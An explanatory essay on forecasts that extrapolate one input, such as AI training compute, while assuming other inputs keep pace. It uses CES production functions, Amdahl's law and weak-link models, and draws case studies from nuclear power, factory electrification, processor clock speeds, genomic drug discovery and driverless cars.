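# Technology and AI forecasts that track one input and assume the others keep pace

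## What is the error, and why can one scarce input hold back the rest?

Technology forecasters estimate when a machine, a method or a level of performance will arrive. They survey experts, follow prediction markets and write scenarios, and very often they extrapolate from a quantity that has grown steadily for years. In artificial intelligence, that quantity is usually computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes "compute-centric" models, which project the arrival of advanced AI from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the amount of computation developers use for training.

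Extending such a trend is a reasonable start. Computing power grows because of the economics of hardware and heavy investment, and Sarma and colleagues count this growth among the few inputs to AI forecasts with real predictive signal. But almost nothing is produced from a single input. An AI system needs chips, electricity, data, people with ideas, and trial runs to find out which ideas work.

A single-driver forecast extends the trend of one input and leaves the other necessary inputs out, or assumes that they keep pace. Suppose someone forecasts the number of electric cars on the road from the falling price of batteries. Drivers also need chargers, and the forecast can go wrong about chargers in three ways:

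1. The forecaster leaves chargers out, so that the number of cars depends on battery prices alone.
2. The forecaster mentions chargers and assumes that they multiply as fast as the cars do.
3. The forecaster gives chargers a growth rate of their own, and the rate is too high.

Leaving chargers out and assuming that they keep up will usually produce the same number, because the forecaster fits the line to years in which cars and chargers grew together. But readers can check the assumption against a count of chargers only if the forecast states it. An over-optimistic growth rate is the easiest of the three errors to fix, since the structure is right and only one number is wrong. It can still cause a large error, because growth compounds. If chargers grow by 20 percent a year and the forecaster expected 50 percent, then after five years there will be 2.5 times as many as at the start, instead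 of the 7.6 times forecast.

That threefold shortfall matters less if drivers have a substitute for a charger. People with a driveway can use an ordinary socket instead.

### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Compute is the amount of computation that goes into training, testing or running an AI system, and engineers usually count it in arithmetic operations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires, so efficiency rises as better methods reduce that requirement. The paper's simplest measure is the cost of matching GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at predicting text. That cost fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure efficiency multiplied by about 2.5 each year.

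Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains this year's model with 10 times as much compute as last year's, using methods that are 3 times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 30-fold. A compute-centric forecast estimates when a capability will arrive by projecting when enough effective compute will be available.

*GATE* (2025), a paper that models AI automation and its economic effects, defends the number as convenient and notes that the major AI companies use it in their planning, but also describes some of what it leaves out. Part of any training run has to happen in sequence, so ten times as many chips are a poor substitute for chips that run ten times as fast. A new method may help large models more than small ones, or the reverse. Progress may also be faster at reducing the resources needed for old capabilities than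 at reaching new ones. The 700-fold saving for GPT-2, for example, applies to 2019 performance and does not show how much new methods have extended what the best models can do.

Multiplying chips by efficiency implies that a tenfold gain in efficiency makes up for a tenfold shortage of chips, at any scale. The product also leaves out data, staff and trial runs. Whether these simplifications are reasonable depends on how far one input can substitute for another, which economists have standard tools to analyze.

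### One input grows 100-fold and the other stays put

A production function is a formula for calculating the quantity of output from the quantities of inputs. With two inputs, they are traditionally capital, K, and labour, L. In AI research, K could be compute and L the thinking that people and AI systems do. We can choose units so that K, L and output, Y, all start at 1.

In the strictest case the inputs work only in fixed proportions:

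Y = min(K, L)

One driver goes with one lorry, and extra drivers sit idle. A more forgiving formula is the Cobb–Douglas function, here with equal weights:

Y = K^½ × L^½

Each doubling of L now multiplies output by about 1.41, however scarce K has become. The third formula contains the other two. It is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, CES for short:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

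The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Economists estimate it from prices. When one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other, firms that minimise their costs increase their use of it relative to the other by about σ percent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the function in this way for AI companies, with Cobb–Douglas as the special case σ = 1. As σ falls to 0, the function comes to require the inputs in fixed proportions. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, so more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of the other. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and enough of either can replace the other entirely.

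Now let L grow 100-fold while K stays at 1.

- At σ = 0, output is min(1, 100), which is 1. Nothing happens.
- At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98.
- At σ = 1, output is the square root of 100, which is 10.
- At σ = 2, ρ is ½ and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

A forecaster who tracked only L, and had learned from a past in which K and L grew together, would have predicted 100 in every case. Ramani and Wang, in an essay that collects reasons to doubt that AI will soon cause explosive economic growth, use a toy economy with the same arithmetic as σ = 0.5. In it, AI makes writing think-pieces 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, and the economy may only double because think-pieces can't substitute for housing.

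Below σ = 1 output has a ceiling. The exponent ρ is negative there, so the term with L in it shrinks towards zero as L grows, and what remains depends on K alone. With equal weights the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting output. Its height varies enormously:

| σ | Output if L grows 100-fold | Output if L grows a million-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
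| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

The same ceilings appear in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI could keep speeding up its own improvement with no new hardware. Without knowing σ, a forecaster can conclude little from the finding that two inputs are complements. At σ = 0.5, growth in L adds almost nothing after the first few doublings, while at σ = 0.91 the ceiling is so high that hardly any forecast would come near it.

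How much a scarce input holds back the rest therefore depends on σ, which is hard to measure over the range that matters. Forethought notes that the usual estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while a runaway in AI research would change it by several orders of magnitude. In the CES formula, doubling L raises output 1.33-fold at σ = 0.5, 1.41-fold at σ = 1 and 1.46-fold at σ = 2. An economist with ordinary noisy data could barely tell those results apart, but if L rises 100-fold, output rises 2-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold respectively. The available estimates of σ for AI research fall on both sides of 1.

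These ceilings need care for two more reasons. First, they depend on the starting mix of inputs, which the table assumes is balanced. If L begins at a hundredth of K, then even at σ = 0.5 a 100-fold rise in L raises output about 50-fold, because L was the bottleneck. Second, σ may change over time. Forethought relays the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that a firm that suddenly has many more workers cannot do much with them until it gets more machines, but over the years people invent methods that suit the new mix, and σ drifts up towards 1. Forethought adds that very fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That is conjecture, but a short-run estimate of σ would miss any such adjustment.

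### Amdahl's law, O-rings and weak links

Computer engineers met the same arithmetic early. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the enthusiasm for machines made of many processors working in parallel. Data housekeeping, he reported, took up 40 percent of executed instructions and had done so for about ten years, and it seemed to have to run in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third. This overhead alone would therefore hold throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. His paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name is

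Speedup = 1/(s + p/N)

where s is the share of the work that has to run in sequence, p is the rest, and N is the number of processors. However large N becomes, the speedup never exceeds 1/s. With s and p both at one half and N at 100 the answer is 1.98, the same as in the CES example with σ = 0.5, and for the same reason: the times of two necessary steps add up. Cunningham and colleagues carry this over to AI software. If a system depends on two computations whose costs add, and AI helps to improve only one of them, the benefit fades as that computation shrinks to a negligible part of the bill.

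Two decades later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work was sequential, for which Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson's team got speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. Amdahl's formula is correct for a problem of fixed size, but people with a bigger computer run bigger problems. They choose finer grids and more time steps, so the parallel part of the work grows while the sequential part stays about the same size. Amdahl had himself conceded something similar about single processors, where engineers had overcome one obstacle after another even though it was hard at any given moment to see how they would overcome the next.

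Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, is concerned with quality. The name comes from the seals that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In Kremer's model a product passes through n tasks, and q stands for the share of its full value that one can expect to survive each task:

Expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

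Here k is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if every task went perfectly. Ten tasks with a q of 0.95 preserve about 60 percent of the value. If one of them slips to 0.5, the figure drops to 32 percent, and perfecting the other nine raises it only to 50 percent. Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a production chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of a good one. A forecaster who counts units of an input, whether workers or chips, will overlook a shortage of quality.

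Growth economists call this the weak-links argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model the economy, and then research, as a CES combination of many tasks with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1. New ideas come from a function F(BK, CS), where K is the capital that performs the automated research tasks, S is the researchers who perform the rest, and B and C depend on how many tasks are automated. As capital grows relative to researchers, the researchers become the limiting input. In the long run the flow of ideas is proportional to CS, and more capital doesn't increase it. A single burst of automation then raises the level of output but doesn't change the long-run growth rate in the standard case where ideas get harder to find. If σ is 1, the same burst raises growth permanently. If σ is above 1, capital accumulation is enough for explosive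 growth under fairly general conditions, even without automation.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe the limiting case. If every task but one yielded infinite output, total output would equal that of the remaining task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and the large ones common in the AI industry to disagreement over such weak links.

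The weak-link argument still allows for large economic gains. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of the productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Most of the growth therefore came from removing weak links by automating more tasks. In their simulations, weak links slow the acceleration of growth, but growth still becomes explosive around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has.

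### Why a good fit can hide the problem

In all three production functions, if K and L both grow tenfold, output grows tenfold, whatever σ is. A history in which the inputs grew in step is therefore compatible with every row of the table above. A forecaster who plots output against L on logarithmic axes will find a straight line with a slope of 1 and no scatter, and another thirty years of the same data would not help determine σ. If K then stops growing, the fitted line still predicts that the next tenfold rise in L will multiply output by 10, but the actual multiple is 1 at σ = 0, 1.8 at σ = 0.5, 3.2 at σ = 1 and 4.3 at σ = 2.

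AI data look much like this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated how fast training methods improve, notes that better algorithms and larger scale arrived together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Earlier work measured algorithmic progress per year, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the possibility that the steady growth of compute, rather than the passing of time, drove much of it. By its extrapolation, two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the replacement of an older network design, the LSTM, by the transformer that underlies today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. The benefit of both depends on scale. If that is right, a forecaster who multiplies a compute trend by an independent trend in algorithms is treating one driver as two, and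 a slowdown in compute would slow both trends.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how this can affect a forecast. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The evaluation group METR found that time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over those years, and for OpenAI the two grew at nearly the same rate. A forecaster can extend the time-horizon trend by itself or assume that compute growth drove it, and both methods give the same forecast until compute growth slows.

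Their model takes the second view. Time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiment compute, meaning the computation that researchers spend on trial runs. From this, and from the steady growth of both series, they derive

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

with c a constant, so that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. They then put in OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A time horizon of one month arrives in 2033, where the simple trend gives 2029. The authors call the scenario primarily illustrative, and the model excludes by assumption the case in which AI researchers speed up progress without more compute. Newer systems have also outrun the seven-month pace. As a demonstration it holds up well all the same, because a single set of past observations supports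 both dates.

Separating the effects of the inputs requires cases where one changed and the others did not. Whitfill and colleagues looked for such cases in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope for compute explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation in the logarithm of time horizon. The line flattened a little at the top, possibly because a second input, data, did not keep pace. Llama models of every size trained on the same body of text, so the larger ones had less data for their size. Correcting for this kind of imbalance raised the share explained to 95 percent. Two families provide limited evidence, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive.

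### When a single-driver forecast does no harm

Sometimes the tracked input is the bottleneck, and then a forecast that ignores the others is correct. If production needs K and L in a fixed one-to-one proportion, with K at 1 and L at 100, output follows K alone until K has grown 100-fold. Whitfill and colleagues make a similar assumption when they let compute, rather than the number of researchers, set the pace of algorithmic progress. They say their model is only as good as that approximation.

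The forecast is also safe while something makes the inputs grow together. Adding human researchers to the same model leaves the equation unchanged as long as labour and compute grow at similar rates, which the paper describes as plausible. A company that doubles its research budget will tend to buy more of both. Scarcity also attracts money. Cunningham and colleagues describe loops in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. An input that looks likely to fall behind may therefore catch up, and a forecaster who projects today's shortage forward without allowing for this response makes the opposite error.

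Spending more money cannot eliminate lead time, the delay between deciding to expand an input and having it in use. If the tracked input doubles every six months and another input takes two years to expand, the tracked input can grow 16-fold before the response to a shortage arrives. With plenty of spare capacity at the start, the delay will have no noticeable effect. Without it, a forecast can correctly predict what will happen but be badly wrong about when.

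That leaves the case where the inputs are only weak complements. Forethought thinks that σ for AI research most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1, and that the exact value within this range makes little difference over the first one to three orders of magnitude of growth in labour. In the equal-weight formula, it matters somewhat more. A thousandfold rise in L raises output tenfold at σ = 0.83 and 32-fold at σ = 1. The importance of a threefold error depends on how fast output is growing. It moves the forecast date by about nineteen months if output doubles every year, and by more than eleven years if output grows by 10 percent a year.

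## Which past forecasts failed because a second input did not keep pace?

Writers on technology often use the same five examples of failed forecasts that tracked a single input: nuclear power, electric motors in factories, processor clock speeds, medicines from gene sequencing, and driverless cars. In each case something improved quickly, but the expected result came late or never came. That alone doesn't show that a lagging input caused the miss, because demand may have fallen or governments may have intervened. Some of the forecasters also knew about the input that later held back progress.

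### Nuclear power

The attraction of nuclear power was cheap fuel. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article by Gielecki and Hewlett for the federal Energy Information Administration, describes early studies forecasting that fuel would become an almost negligible part of the cost of electricity. American utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. Resources' *Atomic Power Plants*, written during the boom, counted plans for 30 new plants in the first nine and a half months of 1967. It also noted that the Atomic Energy Commission, then responsible for civilian reactors, had consistently raised its long-range projections.

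In 1972 the commission forecast that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The country had 99 gigawatts in May 1994, and capacity slipped a little over the rest of the decade, so even the bottom of the range was about eight times the actual figure. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that the government had once expected capacity to grow by almost 700 gigawatts in the 1990s alone.

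Fuel was a poor input to track, because construction typically makes up 60 to 70 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity. Gielecki and Hewlett give construction costs for 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977, in 1982 dollars and without interest. Utilities that started building in 1966 and 1967 expected to pay $298 per kilowatt and paid $623. Those that started in 1974 and 1975 expected a higher cost, $615, but paid $2,346. Even when a plant was 90 percent complete, its final cost exceeded the owners' latest estimate by about 14 percent.

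Experience failed to bring costs down for several reasons. Companies moved to large reactors before they had learned much from small ones. Most plants were custom designs, and each took so long to build that its lessons came too late for the next. Safety regulators required changes to plants already under construction, particularly after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The IAEA Bulletin, published by the United Nations' nuclear agency, also cited shortages of critical components and trouble with financing. It conceded that nuclear forecasts had come to depend on the forecaster's optimism and the date of the forecast.

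Slower growth in demand also explains a large part of the miss. American electricity demand grew by 8.3 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, and by 2.9 percent a year over the next two decades. From 1973 to 2000, the faster rate would multiply demand by 8.6 and the slower one by 2.2. Someone who extended the old rate but was right about everything else, including nuclear power's share of the market, would have overestimated capacity about fourfold. The commission may have assumed growth slower than 8.3 percent, so fourfold is an upper estimate. If demand did account for a fourfold error, construction and everything else would account for the remaining factor of two to four. The error was common at the time. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences shows several models from the early 1970s, all of which drastically overestimated how much energy the United States would use in 2000.

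Three Mile Island is a weaker explanation, because the collapse in orders came first. Utilities placed their last order in 1978 and never finished any reactor ordered after 1973. According to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, official expectations for 2000 had already dropped to 340 gigawatts before the accident. The accident did make existing plants more expensive to run. Tighter regulation was a major reason the average plant went from 150 employees in 1977 to more than 1,000 in 1990. By 1992 a nuclear plant cost as much to run, fuel included, as one that burned coal, oil or gas, so nuclear power had lost the advantage in running costs that started the boom.

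The commission's forecasters took construction into account, but they misjudged both its cost and how much electricity people would want. The reactors work and supplied 21 percent of the country's electricity in 1993, but American nuclear capacity has stayed close to 100 gigawatts since then.

### Electric motors in factories

Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Productivity took longer to rise. In American manufacturing, output relative to inputs of capital and labour grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929 (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies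 and Surges in Productivity*).

The economist Paul David had made this delay famous in 1990 with his paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, and David asked them to imagine someone observing the electrical age in 1900. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats the paper's finding that only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting two decades after the invention of the light bulb.

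Factories had to change before electric motors could help them much. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and all the shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Early buyers of electric motors replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later, they used group drive, which gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally, they adopted unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, and removed the shafts.

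Cheaper power alone saved little, since energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost. The large gains came from rearranging the work. Owners could place machines in the order of production and run overhead cranes where shafts had been in the way. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 or 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. But these gains required new buildings, new machine tools and people who knew how to plan both. Because the gains were not automatic, the Detroit Edison Company offered from 1905 to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering for free.

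It is harder to find a contemporary who got the forecast wrong. *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines* (Wengenroth, 1993) describes some early hopes that were about reviving small workshops and craft businesses rather than factory productivity. The nearest thing to a failed forecast in Devine's account is G. S. Dunn's. In a 1904 discussion among engineers, he felt "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have individual motors. This arrangement, called unit drive, became the usual method only in the 1920s, and a General Electric engineer was still defending group drive for many uses in 1926. Dunn was right about the outcome but roughly fifteen to twenty years early. In the same discussion, F. B. Duncan identified the bottleneck, saying that there would be no permanent advance without a complete redesign of machine tools around the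 motor.

Neither of them forecast a date or a rate of productivity growth. The idea that forecasters saw motors in 1900 and expected a productivity boom by 1910 comes largely from hindsight, so electrification is better evidence of how long benefits can take than of how forecasters err.

Factory layout explains only part of the delay. David and Wright attribute much of the slow adoption to owners who could not profitably scrap serviceable steam-era plants, but also to the price of electricity, which fell substantially only after about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe ended at around the same time. After 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave owners a strong reason to reorganise, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave them the money. David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation for the surge, but motors still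 mattered, since the productivity of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most.

### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes each second. During the 1990s Intel raised the clock frequency of its leading chips 50-fold. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, attributes a factor of about 13 to manufacturing technology, chiefly smaller transistors, and a factor of 4 to better chip design. Smaller transistors switch faster, so Intel's forecasters expected clock frequencies to keep rising. *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000) reported that Intel planned 10 GHz processors within five to ten years. In February 2001 Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, predicted 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. That June Intel (2001) told the press to expect nearly 20 GHz in about 2007.

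Intel's Pentium 4 stopped at 3.8 GHz. Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) relayed reports that Intel had abandoned a 4 GHz version.

The reason was mostly heat. AnandTech, a hardware review site, gives the approximate formula for the power that a chip uses when its transistors switch:

Power ≈ ½ × C × V² × A × f

Here C is electrical capacitance, V is voltage, A is the level of activity and f is the clock frequency. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out why smaller transistors need not make a chip hotter. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension, and the voltage, by a factor of 1.4. Capacitance falls 1.4-fold, V² falls 2-fold, and the frequency can rise 1.4-fold. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so every square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. If the dimensions shrink and the frequency rises but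 the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, and the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

Voltage stopped falling because of current leakage. A transistor switches on above a threshold voltage, and when engineers lower that threshold, more current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. Thinner insulation also leaks more. In the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4, which used up to 115 watts, leakage consumed between 35 and 50 percent of the power.

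Intel's forecasters anticipated the heat problem. Gelsinger calculated in the same paper that extending past trends would make power consumption prohibitive. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported his warning that chips on their current path would run as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade. In November, Intel (2001) called power and heat the decade's biggest issues and set its engineers a goal of ten times the speed with no increase in power. *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* (LaPedus, 2003) reported that the company still expected processors to reach 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade and was developing "sleep transistors" to control leakage.

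Intel's forecasters assumed that engineers would solve a known problem. They had some reason to be optimistic. In 1989 Intel had predicted that a processor in 2000 would run at over 250 MHz, and the Pentium 4 launched in 2000 at 1.5 GHz. Part of the promised solution also worked. In 2007 Intel brought a new insulating material into production that sharply reduced leakage, but clock speeds did not return to their earlier rate of growth.

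Other factors also limited processor speed. Signals took about as long as ever to cross a chip's longer wires, even as transistors switched faster. Memory chips got about 10 percent faster each year while processors got 40 to 60 percent faster, so processors spent more of their time waiting for memory. Few buyers would pay for elaborate cooling. Still, the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) names power as the principal reason for the slowdown.

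More than two decades later, the fastest ordinary desktop processors peak at around 6 GHz. Gelsinger's other prediction for 2010, a billion transistors on a chip, came true, and designers used the transistors as he had recommended, by putting several processors on one chip. An Intel researcher quoted by AnandTech estimated that two smaller processors could give 70 to 80 percent more performance, compared with 40 percent from a single large one. Only programs that can divide their work among processors get the full benefit, as Amdahl's law implies. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results on a standard test between 2017 and 2024, and finds that performance was still improving long after clock rates levelled off. A forecast of computing performance made in 2000 would have been much closer than a forecast of clock rates.

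### Gene sequencing and new medicines

Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and roughly $1,000 by the mid-2010s. When President Bill Clinton announced the first draft of the genome in June 2000, he expected it to revolutionise the treatment of most diseases, but he gave no date. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* (2001), Francis Collins, who led the public sequencing project, and the geneticist Victor McKusick expected that by 2020 companies would be selling gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure, mental illness and many other conditions.

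Drug research became less efficient while DNA sequencing improved. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of around 80-fold after inflation. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards in a reference to Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip). In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell compares the decline with improvements in DNA sequencing that outpaced even those in computer chips.

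A gene sequence is an early step towards a medicine. Researchers must find a target, usually a protein, and then show that changing it alters the disease in people, a step called target validation. Chemists have to make a molecule that acts on the target safely, and doctors have to test it in trials that last years, because many diseases develop slowly. Cheap sequencing speeds up the search for targets, but the later steps still take about as long as before. In one of the best outcomes so far, researchers linked mutations in a gene called PCSK9 to high cholesterol in 2003, and regulators approved the first drugs that block its protein in 2015. This took twelve years even though people born with a broken copy of the gene, who have low cholesterol and appear healthy, had already provided much of the validation.

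Scannell and the statistician Jim Bosley quantified the problem in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They modelled drug discovery as a search in which laboratory tests predict, with varying accuracy, how a compound will work in patients. In their model, raising the correlation between the test and the clinical result by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. This resembles Kremer's argument about quality and quantity. Faster sequencing and screening multiply the number of candidates, and a poor test then passes more of the wrong ones.

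Slow validation only partly explains Eroom's law, though, because the decline began half a century before the genome project finished. Scannell and colleagues blame several things. Each new drug has to improve on a growing number of old ones. Regulators have become stricter. Companies also began screening compounds against single molecular targets while they still understood the diseases poorly. On that last explanation, progress in molecular biology may itself have led companies to choose drugs in a less reliable way.

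Collins and McKusick allowed nearly twenty years for their forecast to come true, so they are unlikely to have thought that sequencing was enough. The forecast was partly right. Many newer cancer drugs target particular mutations, but treatment for common mental illnesses and high blood pressure has not changed in a comparable way.

Productivity has stopped falling, however. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that approvals per dollar had levelled off around 2010 and then risen. They suggested that better information about targets, a shift towards rarer diseases and more flexible regulators had helped. American regulators approved 50 new drugs in 2024, about twice the annual average of the 2000s. Genetics has contributed to the recovery. Minikel and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a drug whose target has support from human genetics is 2.6 times as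 likely to get from first trials to approval as one without it. Cheap sequencing of large populations has thus begun to ease the shortage of good targets, a decade or two after the original excitement.

### Driverless cars

In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla was already selling cars with the cameras and computer he considered sufficient, so he was effectively counting hardware and assuming that a software update would make the cars drive themselves. Ford had made a slightly more cautious promise in 2016, to have cars without steering wheels or pedals in commercial service by 2021. Neither forecast came true.

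Two things lagged. The cars had to cope with situations too rare to appear often in anyone's test data, and companies needed evidence that the cars were safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much evidence in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for RAND. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet has exactly that death rate, r, the probability of driving n miles without a death is

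e^(−r × n)

To be 95 percent confident that a self-driving fleet has a death rate no worse than that of human drivers, its operator needs about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with the human death rate would have about a 5 percent chance of driving that far without one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the distance. Better sensors would not reduce the miles required, but a bigger fleet would cover them sooner. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates much faster.

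Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a service without human drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, so it met the date on a small scale. In November 2026, Fortune reported that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

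Rare situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued city service. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

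Regulation doesn't explain the early years of the delay well. Arizona put few obstacles in the way of driverless cars, yet Waymo carried passengers around Phoenix for more than three years before it opened a driverless service to everyone. Funding seems to have been a bigger problem for some of Waymo's competitors. Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in 2024, a year after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian and California suspended Cruise's permits. The technical delay probably caused some of these funding problems, because investors who had expected a product by 2020 were less willing to fund one that would arrive in 2030.

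### Late arrival and no arrival

| Technology | Forecast | What lagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 825–1,500 GW in the US by 2000 (made in 1972) | Affordable construction; demand also slowed | About 100 GW, then no growth |
| Factory motors | A motor on even very small machines "soon" (1904) | Buildings, machine tools, skills, cheap electricity | Usual practice in the 1920s |
| Clock speed | 10 GHz between 2005 and 2010 (2000) | Voltage and heat | Never reached; several processors per chip instead |
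| Gene-based medicines | Drugs for many common diseases by 2020 (2001) | Target validation and trials | Partly true; approvals per dollar rising since about 2010 |
| Driverless cars | A million robotaxis in 2020 (2019) | Rare situations and proof of safety | Over half a million Waymo rides a week in late 2026 |

Forecasters usually knew about the second input and expected it to improve on schedule, as it had in the past or as their plans required. Duncan, Gelsinger, and Kalra and Paddock all described the bottleneck in print before it made the forecasts fail, and Gelsinger did so in the same paper as his failed forecast. American utilities repeatedly raised their cost estimates, but the estimates were still too low. Musk's forecast comes closest to omitting the second input.

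Electric motors, gene-based drugs and driverless cars arrived later than forecast, but in each case the lagging input kept improving. Owners had to replace old factories as they wore out, researchers are still learning which genes matter, and driverless cars are still accumulating miles. In contrast, nuclear construction became more expensive with experience, and chip voltage barely changed.

Buyers also had alternatives in the two cases where the forecast outcome never arrived. Electricity from a coal plant is as good to the customer as electricity from a reactor, and when demand slowed, utilities needed fewer plants of any kind. People wanted 10 GHz processors to make programs run faster, and several slower processors could often do that. These substitutes removed most of the reason to keep working on what the forecasters had predicted. A factory owner who wanted to get rid of the overhead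 shafts had no comparable way to avoid a new layout.

It would have been hard to distinguish the two kinds of case by the final result alone. In 1915, after three decades of electric motors and very little productivity growth, electrification could easily have looked like a disappointment. Adoption figures were a better clue. Motors were on their way from a quarter of factory power to more than half, and utilities were building large power stations. By contrast, orders for American reactors had stopped by 1979.

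## How often does the opposite forecast fail?

A forecaster who learns from these failures may instead base forecasts on the scarcest input. This can lead to the opposite error, which is to identify a real bottleneck and assume that nobody will relieve it. Predictions that AI developers would soon run out of training text have this form, as do many older predictions about coal, metals and oil.

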